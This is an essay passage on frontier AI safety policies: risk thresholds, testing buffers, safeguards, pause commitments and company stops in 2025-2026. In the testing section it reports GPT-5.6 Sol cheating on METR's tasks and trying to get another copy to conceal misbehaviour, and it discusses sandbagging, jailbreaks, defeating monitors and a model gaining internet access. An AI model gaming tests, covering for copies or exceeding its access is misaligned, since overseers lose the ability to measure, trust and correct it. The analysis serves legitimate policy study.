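The wording of CB-1 comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy. According to these notes, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time.

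Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a would-be attacker by their level of training, whereas Google DeepMind describes one by their resources. A model that helped only a rich group with no biologists, or only a lone graduate student with few resources, could therefore reach one company's threshold and not another's.

None of the companies specifies how many of these people must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 revision, notes that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly" doesn't specify a number either. The Carnegie Endowment's example, with its 10 percent chance of success, was more exact than any threshold in the table.

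The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so a new model doesn't look safer merely because other models have since become more dangerous. Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on releasing its models' weights, used wording that appeared to have the opposite effect. Its model would not "uniquely" enable an attack if the attacker could already get the same help from a competitor's model. Raman and colleagues warn about this slippery slope.

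Google DeepMind refers to "expected harm", a term that belongs to risk thresholds. The company doesn't give an amount, so outsiders can't tell how much added harm it would consider severe.

What happens when a model reaches a threshold depends on the company and the level. Much as in its 2023 framework, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

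Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for new weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state programme's ability to develop such weapons. By early 2026 the wording referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, replaced this with the description in the table, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company regarded it as a clarification.

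A model that gives a well-funded team of biologists a great deal of help but can't replace the best specialist in the field could have met the earlier description, but it would not meet the new one. Anthropic may have good reasons for thinking that the new wording captures the real danger better, but it changed the threshold when its models were already capable enough for the difference to matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the policy changes.

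Raman and colleagues would set the lines lower. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety and trigger action when an increase in risk is "substantial", by which they mean little more than detectable, before it becomes severe. For models whose weights a company plans to release, they suggest a limit well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. They also want some thresholds set without counting safeguards, because users can get around nearly all safeguards with clever prompts or remove them by further training. In the invented example, that would mean judging the model on its 500 expected deaths and ignoring both assessors' estimates of the safeguards.

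### Should a company state how much risk it accepts?

Simeon Campos, who had been working on technical standards for AI, objected to RSPs a month after ARC Evals proposed them. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he wrote that organisations in other dangerous industries first decide how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. They then list everything that might go wrong, estimate each risk, and add safeguards until the estimates fall within the limit. RSPs start with a few worrying abilities and never state an acceptable level of risk, so in his view nobody can tell whether a model that passes the tests is safe enough.

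Campos illustrated this with Anthropic's first policy, which described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. For a catastrophic risk, it matters greatly whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand, and Campos doubted that Anthropic could show that the chance was below one in a thousand. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at which most people with a life-sciences degree could, with a model's help, develop bioweapons as well as specialists with doctorates. He asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of them could do so, and argued that the question can't be answered without a stated level of acceptable risk.

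He gave a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity as an example of how a company might express its limit, not as a recommendation. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so even this limit allows for at least 80,000 expected deaths, which may be why a company would prefer to write "significantly".

Campos also complained that companies had no systematic way to find the risks their thresholds left out, such as those from several abilities in combination. He noted that serious nuclear accidents have tended to surprise the engineers. He also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several gave figures above 1 percent, and some as high as 5 percent. The poll was informal, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk itself, but they show that informed people could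 read Anthropic's description of a manageable model and see an enormous danger in it.

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges across industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000, so an AI company copying another industry's limit would have a wide range to choose from.

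The main reply to Campos is that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough to base decisions on them. Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds in principle but concede that there is little data from past incidents, that researchers poorly understand why models fail, and that the worst outcomes are rare events, for which estimates are unreliable in any field. A company that wants to release a model would also have reason to choose an assessor whose estimate favours release. The resulting estimate would look more scientific than a judgement about capabilities but might be more misleading.

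There are partial remedies. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each stage of an attack, from planning and obtaining materials to releasing the pathogen, so that no assessor can steer the overall estimate towards a desired result. Regulators could also check the companies' estimates or make their own.

Campos had anticipated some of this, arguing that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare and poorly understood accidents, and that their industry became more careful by repeatedly trying to estimate the risks. He also argued that if a developer cannot show that the risk is below an acceptable level, its risk management has failed, whatever the reason. Koessler and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty by advising developers to rely mainly on capability tests for now, because the results are much less uncertain. Campos's rule, applied strictly, might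 well have stopped the development of frontier models in 2023, while their advice lets development continue under thresholds that may turn out to be in the wrong place.

In a reply to Campos's post, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the existing RSPs were insufficient but thought this was not the real disagreement. He thought governments that wrote RSPs into policy would find it easier to pass better rules later, and that Campos was wrong to expect few further chances to pass them. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, another defence, argues that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduces risk, because it creates urgency about safeguards and makes a pause more likely if they aren't ready. These are reasons to have an RSP, but they do not answer Campos's question about how much risk remains when a company follows one.

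Campos and the Centre's researchers agree more about what to do next than their conclusions suggest. Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and experts in AI and risk management. The panel would publish its methods and estimate, for example, the yearly chance that a particular state steals an ASL-3 model, or that a catastrophic accident happens before the tests for ASL-4 give a warning. Such estimates could show that a capability threshold was far too lax without making any single release depend on a disputed figure. A company could also publish them to meet the Seoul requirement to explain how it chose its thresholds.

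### Who should decide

Even with better risk estimates, deciding how much risk is acceptable would require value judgments. Someone has to weigh possible deaths against medical advances and decide how much expense a given reduction in risk is worth. They must also choose between holding back some safe models and releasing some dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model.

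Regulators in other industries have mostly copied one another's limits. Some have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and a few have tried to compare costs and benefits in full. Maritime regulators, for example, calculated aviation's benefit, measured by airline revenue, for each death it risks, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the revenue of the company whose model made it.

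They conclude that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to set risk thresholds. The people who would die in an attack may not be the company's customers and have no say in its policy, and the company has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable. But a regulator could not set good thresholds alone, because an accurate risk estimate also requires information from companies. They know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

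For risks that build up across society, Raman and colleagues would have researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms are, regulators set the level that society will accept, and developers keep their models below it. For single catastrophic events, they hold the developer responsible for estimating the risk but expect governments to be involved too. Under paragraph II, by contrast, a company can do all of this itself and take advice from others.

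By November 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, was asking for companies to have less discretion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation on frontier AI. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he proposed having government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models. Regulators could then block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if they considered the risks unacceptable.

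## Testing models against the threshold and choosing safeguards

A company that has set a threshold still has to find out that a model is approaching it in time to act. In a 2023 proposal, METR, then called ARC Evals, asked for tests that would promptly catch early warning signs. A month later, the UK government suggested that developers test a model at set points during training and fine-tuning (further training after the first, long run), extensively before deployment, and at regular intervals afterwards. They might also reassess the model after giving it new tools, because the ability to use other software may make it more dangerous.

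In paragraph I of the pledge announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Apparently each company can decide when that is. This makes the tests that matter most for security optional. A company that first tests a model just before launch may discover that it has held dangerous weights for months without adequate security. The pledge also says companies should consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate".

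Most companies with a published policy have gone somewhat further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies and finds that nine cover when or how often the company will test. The exceptions are those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

### Buffers

A model can pass the threshold between tests, however often a company runs them. The UK government called this "overshooting" and suggested lower "buffer thresholds", which would oblige a company to act before its model reached the level of real concern. METR (2024) built an example test protocol on the same principle. METR meant it only as a conservative early warning, partly because testers who have made some effort to draw out a model's abilities can't be sure that someone else wouldn't draw out much stronger ones.

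Anthropic set a numerical safety buffer in its 2023 policy, which it has since rewritten. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train if training methods had never improved. A better training method therefore raises a model's effective compute even if the company buys no more chips. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

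Suppose models become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests should trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at just under 10 units and finds nothing. The next test comes at just under 40 units and triggers. The model's effective compute could still grow by half before it became dangerous, which gives staff time to run slower and more thorough tests. The table repeats the calculation for smaller margins.

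| Margin between trigger and danger | Tests trigger at | Worst case at the next test | Result, if danger begins at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 10 units | Just under 40 | Room to grow by half |
| Fourfold | 15 units | Just under 60 | Almost no room |
| Threefold | 20 units | Just under 80 | The model is already dangerous |

The margin has to be larger than the interval between tests. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test at every sixfold increase, so it would have needed a margin of more than sixfold to get the same protection.

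Anthropic could control the interval between tests, but it could only estimate the margin. It couldn't be sure that a test would trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level without knowing where that level was, which the tests were meant to help find out. The policy had procedures for errors in both directions. If a test had triggered far too early, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it continued training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

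### Naming safeguards in advance

The UK government wanted companies to decide which safeguards a model would need before it reached a threshold, and to commit to taking certain steps in development or deployment only if those safeguards were in place. The company would then assess the residual risk, since the safeguards might turn out to be too weak. It could, for example, accept the risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable".

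Under paragraph III of the Seoul pledge, companies "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" to keep risks within their thresholds. The paragraph gives two examples, changing how a system behaves and securing unreleased weights, but doesn't require a company to commit to any particular measure at any particular threshold. A company could comply by describing which team will choose the safeguards and how. Outsiders would then have no list of safeguards to check. They could check only whether the company had followed its process, which would tell them less about the danger.

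There is a reasonable case for the looser wording, because safeguards improve and a list can go out of date. Anthropic moved in this direction. Its 2023 policy required many dozens of hours of attacks by world-class experts on each dangerous topic, and at least 30 days of stored records of what people asked the model. By 2025 its main requirement for deploying a model with a dangerous ability was that the safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. The policy still listed types of safeguard, such as monitoring and rapid repairs, but the company had to judge whether they together met that requirement.

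Paragraph V partly makes up for this. Companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds and check that safeguards are adequate, and to identify more safeguards as needed. They also promise to take account of emerging best practice and international standards, so a company that ignored a safeguard all its competitors had adopted would at least be expected to justify that choice. But the paragraph doesn't specify how much a company should invest or how often it should check.

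METR found measures for safer deployment in all twelve company policies, and measures to secure model weights in all but Naver's. It counted any policy that mentioned such measures, however weak or strong they were.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was close to the later CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

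The most direct evidence came from a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

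According to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of the results, the group without the model scored 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each give or take 13 points. That is a 2.53-fold improvement, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The Opus 4 group would have reached the limit by scoring 70 percent, seven points higher. If both scores were off by 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the limit.

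Other evidence suggested danger but was inconclusive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

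Anthropic had decided to add the safeguards before it had these results. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it expected a model to reach the threshold soon, and it wanted to practise running the safeguards before it needed them. Anthropic presented this as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allowed. But Anthropic also said the policy required stricter safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold. It had not shown this for Opus 4, so the decision was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests.

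The main new safeguard was a set of separate AI models, called classifiers, that monitor what users type and what Claude writes, and block answers that would help with a biological weapon. To train them, Anthropic described three kinds of request (forbidden, harmless, and legitimate but close to the danger) and generated artificial examples of each. Biosecurity experts had advised that building a weapon takes a long time and that a model would contribute mostly by helping repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on stopping "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all the safeguards, rather than on withholding every isolated fact, such as the formula for sarin.

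Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are enormous files, a thief would then need a long time to copy them, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated it as having reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but stated that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help novices that much. The test results were mixed:

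| Test | How the agent did | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | No better than earlier models | All the models, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 percent |
| 108 laboratory protocols with errors to find and fix | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert, who scored 42 percent |
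| Questions on practical knowledge that rarely appears in print | Above 63 percent, a score that beats most experts with doctorates | Below the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus |
| Designing a new biological threat | No significant help beyond existing resources | Experts rated no attempt as Critical |

The first row is the strongest sign of a new ability, but SecureBio, the biosecurity group that ran the test, had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that a good search could answer. The agent failed on fifteen hard virology questions, as o3 had. It had therefore improved mostly at finding and combining published information. SecureBio still thought this would be particularly useful to someone who meant harm, since the agent was better than earlier models at finding the ways to do the most damage for the least effort.

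OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought graduate students with laboratory experience would benefit most. A beginner would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High threshold, and several small improvements could together push a model over it. This is a sound reason to act, because a company that compares each new model only with the last one may never see a jump large enough to worry about.

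### Acting without proof

Neither company could run the ideal experiment, so both had to infer from plans, quiz questions and expert opinions whether a novice could succeed. That inference is weakest near the threshold. Anthropic noted that deciding which side of the threshold a model is on takes longer as the model gets closer to it. In an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked whether companies' tests measure the real risk of amateurs making bioweapons.

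The two possible errors also had very unequal consequences. If the safeguards were unnecessary, the company would pay for some extra computing and frustrate some biologists. If it left them out when they were needed, it might help somebody start a pandemic. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued similarly in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that his company acted when it was not sure it could rule out the risk.

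Caution was also convenient for both companies, because they could add safeguards and still launch. If their safeguards had not been ready, being cautious would have meant delaying a product on the same inconclusive evidence. These two cases don't show how either company would act in that situation.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence. Anthropic kept open the possibility of removing the safeguards from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

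### Judging the risk that remains

After adding safeguards, a company has to decide whether they are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did this for ChatGPT agent using an internal report, and the company published a summary of it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need the model's help over weeks or months. The safeguards would therefore have many chances to catch the attacker, and staff could ban the account even if some dangerous answers got through.

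OpenAI published test results for three of its layers of protection. The first was the model's own training. On difficult prompts written by experts, the model responded safely 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for an earlier model, o4-mini. The second was a fast classifier that caught 96 percent of conversations about biology. It passed these to the third layer, a slower reasoning model, which caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set of examples.

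If these layers failed independently, the two filters would together miss about 20 percent of dangerous answers. The model gave an unsafe answer to 12.1 percent of the difficult prompts, so about 2.4 percent of such prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. That figure is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured each layer on different examples and a phrasing that gets past one layer may well get past the next. Attackers can also keep trying until something works. The filters also hindered ordinary users, since about a third of what the reasoning model flagged in the hard set was acceptable.

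People who attack the whole system can find weaknesses that separate scores would miss. OpenAI had 16 testers with relevant doctorates try to break its safeguards. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat the whole system. Even so, FAR.AI found the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

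Anthropic also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and reported that it had identified effective fixes. In a separate report on whether the safeguards were sufficient, it was most concerned about jailbreaks that would extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

These are judgements about how hard the safeguards are to defeat. They don't produce a number like the expected deaths in the earlier invented example, and outsiders have only part of the evidence. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a post about the system card, one critic pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its framework requires for a High model. The critic added that the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove a claim to have met it.

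### How testing fails

The usual worry is that a test will miss something a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and OpenAI described its results for ChatGPT agent as a lower bound. Testers may use the wrong prompts or give the model too little time. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse the test, and score low on something it could easily do. Companies try to avoid this by testing versions without refusals, and the UK government recommended giving outside testers such versions, along with the ability to fine-tune them. Yet METR found commitments to bring out a model's full abilities in only seven of the twelve policies.

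Tests can also overstate what a model can do. If a model with web access finds the answers to a published test online, its score reflects its ability to search, which may not be what the test is meant to measure. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 43 percent on the laboratory-protocol questions, but later lowered the figure after further work to remove this effect. Scores can also mislead when the product changes during testing. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on two sets of questions, the agent apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought. Its scores fell below o3's, so it would have seemed the weaker system to anyone who saw only the scores.

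A more serious problem arises when a model exploits the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its interim submissions that revealed how METR would check the final one.

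The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

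None of these three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That conclusion may well be correct, but a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it.

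METR could see that its measurement had failed because the cheating was fairly obvious. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would leave much less evidence, since its low score would look like that of a weaker model. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might understand its situation well enough to conceal its abilities under some kinds of testing. A buffer would not help with such a model, because it works only if scores rise as abilities do.

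There is now some evidence for the first half of this problem. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. METR did not report that Sol had hidden any abilities, but OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. OpenAI does not train its models on the reasoning they write out before answering, which makes them less likely to learn to disguise that reasoning. It also monitors how the models are used inside the company. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might only have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, tests before deployment cannot distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one without deep access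 to a company's internal systems. Paragraph I of the Seoul pledge doesn't oblige companies to give outside testers that access.

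## Stopping development or deployment

If a model has passed a threshold and its safeguards aren't good enough, the developer has to hold the model back or break its promise. Holding the model back is likely to be the most expensive part of a threshold commitment, because competitors can take the developer's customers while it waits. METR's proposal, the UK government's practice paper and the Seoul pledge all cover this situation, but they differ considerably on what the developer should do.

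### What the three texts ask for

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, asked whether a developer was prepared to "pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved". This pause would have no fixed length and would cover improvement in general, so a company couldn't satisfy it by shelving one model and training a stronger one. For a model that could copy itself and survive on outside computers, ARC Evals said the developer could confine the model to extremely secure settings, stop further development while studying the risk, or do both.

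The UK government suggested only that companies make "preparations to pause", but it went into more practical detail. A company would prepare to interrupt training, or to reduce access to models already in use, in case a model reached a threshold before the agreed safeguards were in place. It might warn customers that they could lose access and plan how to limit the disruption. Without such a plan, withdrawing a model would hurt customers who had built their businesses on it, and that harm would become an argument for leaving it running. The government also advised companies to release models in small or reversible ways first; once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer cut off access to that model.

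The government left preparations for a pause to each company's discretion, and preparing to pause does not commit a company to doing so. Paragraph IV of the pledge announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments is firmer. Companies set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" when a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, and these must allow further development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, the sixteen companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

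The word "cannot" limits that last promise to cases where no adequate safeguard is possible. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the filter meant to prevent this fails too often. If the engineers expect to fix it in two months, the absolute ban doesn't apply, and it still doesn't if they later ask for two more. The company shouldn't proceed in the meantime, but that restriction comes from a process it wrote for itself.

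Paragraph IV does not use the word "pause". It sets no time limit for a stop, and the only condition for resuming is the company's own assessment of the residual risk. In the earlier invented example, one assessor expected the safeguards to stop 90 percent of additional attacks and her colleague expected 70 percent. A company could adopt the 90 percent estimate, release the model and comply fully. Unlike the earlier texts, the paragraph does not address how to handle dangerous weights that already exist or whether to withdraw a model that customers are using. The first omission matters because developers learn most about a model's abilities after training it, so a promise not to develop a dangerous model may not prevent its weights from existing.

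### Would a conditional pause displace an immediate one?

When ARC Evals published its proposal, some people who feared AI wanted an immediate pause in development and worried that a promise to pause later would replace it. Officials who heard that the leading companies had agreed to stop if their models became dangerous might see no need for a law to stop them now. Meanwhile, the companies could keep training models, relying on tests that ARC Evals itself described as very new.

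Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had replied to Campos, argued in October 2023 that the two demands were compatible. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, and could press for RSPs to include that condition. He also expected companies and governments to agree more readily to stop later, under stated conditions, than to stop immediately.

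His argument works only if somebody can write the condition down and test for it. An RSP lets work continue until a test finds danger, while an immediate pause stops work until somebody shows that continuing is safe. A weak test can neither find the danger nor prove that there isn't any, so work continues under an RSP and stays stopped under a pause.

Other defenders of RSPs conceded much of the critics' case. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even very good RSPs would not eliminate the risk. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce it significantly further. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chips would keep improving, developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some work might move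 to countries with laxer rules. Holden Karnofsky, who helped ARC Evals frame its post and later wrote the Carnegie Endowment piece, would have chosen a global pause if it were up to him. He too was unsure about a partial pause, and saw RSPs as a compromise with people who didn't share his fears.

The two sides therefore disagreed less about the danger than about which kind of pause was politically achievable, and whether asking for a conditional pause would make an immediate one harder to win. ARC Evals' explanation of its 26 October 2023 edits didn't settle this, because it compared conditional pauses only with an immediate pause that was global and reliable, which no government was offering. Conditional pauses are harder to compare with an immediate pause by one country or a few companies.

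### When competitors don't stop

A careful company that stops alone might increase the danger if less careful companies then lead development. ARC Evals therefore suggested that developers write an exception into their policies. A developer could use it only if it believed that the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action". It could then continue scaling in some scenarios while working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

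A developer that used the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to be clear that AI systems, including its own, already posed catastrophic risks. Few executives would want to admit this, and their reluctance is probably the best protection against abuse of the exception. The admission would also give governments a strong reason to intervene. But ARC Evals didn't ask the developer to tell the public, and the developer would still judge for itself whether it had lobbied hard enough and whether its competitors were really so dangerous.

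The Seoul pledge has no such exception. A company could introduce one through its thresholds, because paragraph II lets it base them on any "relevant risk factors". For example, it could define an intolerable risk as one that goes well beyond what competitors' models already make possible. Each reckless release by a competitor would then raise the level of risk the company could accept, without anyone having to acknowledge a drop in safety.

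OpenAI's April 2025 framework has an open version of the exception. When OpenAI announced the revision, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

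Unlike ARC Evals, OpenAI promises to inform the public, but only that it has changed its requirements. ARC Evals wanted the developer to admit that it was doing something unsafe. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the situation is worst, because once one company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may add little to the total risk. If every developer then stays only slightly more careful than the least careful one, they all lower their standards as it does, which is the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues described. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, among other parts of the new framework.

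Anthropic changed its position more sharply. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses that lead.

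Under this rule, a company that is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and needs seven months to finish its safeguards would wait four months, and could then proceed with three months of safety work still to do. A company level with its competitors wouldn't have to wait at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Any delay under the rule would therefore probably be short. The rule is also hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, whatever anyone else is doing.

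In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that Anthropic could build it safely. He also thinks that a company with good practices can raise other companies' standards, and that it has more influence over them if it leads the field. He acknowledged that staying ahead is in tension with safety because it also accelerates the field.

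thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered most of these points. By Amodei's own account, a company can also set an example from second place. The United States has more of a lead over China than Amodei allows, in this critic's view, and other ways to hold China back. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but thezvi found no explanation of how it would discover this. He also wanted Amodei to make clear whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Christiano and Karnofsky had been open about their answers to much the same question in 2023.

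### The stops of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several pieces of work. The table lists the main ones.

| Company and work | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parts of the development and release of its model Astra | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | From 7 August until release on 3 September |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | An attack by its agents on another company, and the early evidence on Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
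| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | From September to 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | From 28 September |
| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | A higher safety standard, not an incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |

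Astra is the clearest case of a stop that began with a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company hadn't worked out how to respond at this level.

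On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. As with ChatGPT agent a year earlier, OpenAI acted while still uncertain about the model's abilities, this time accepting some delay.

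The evidence became stronger over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack on a well-protected browser that let it run commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a file.

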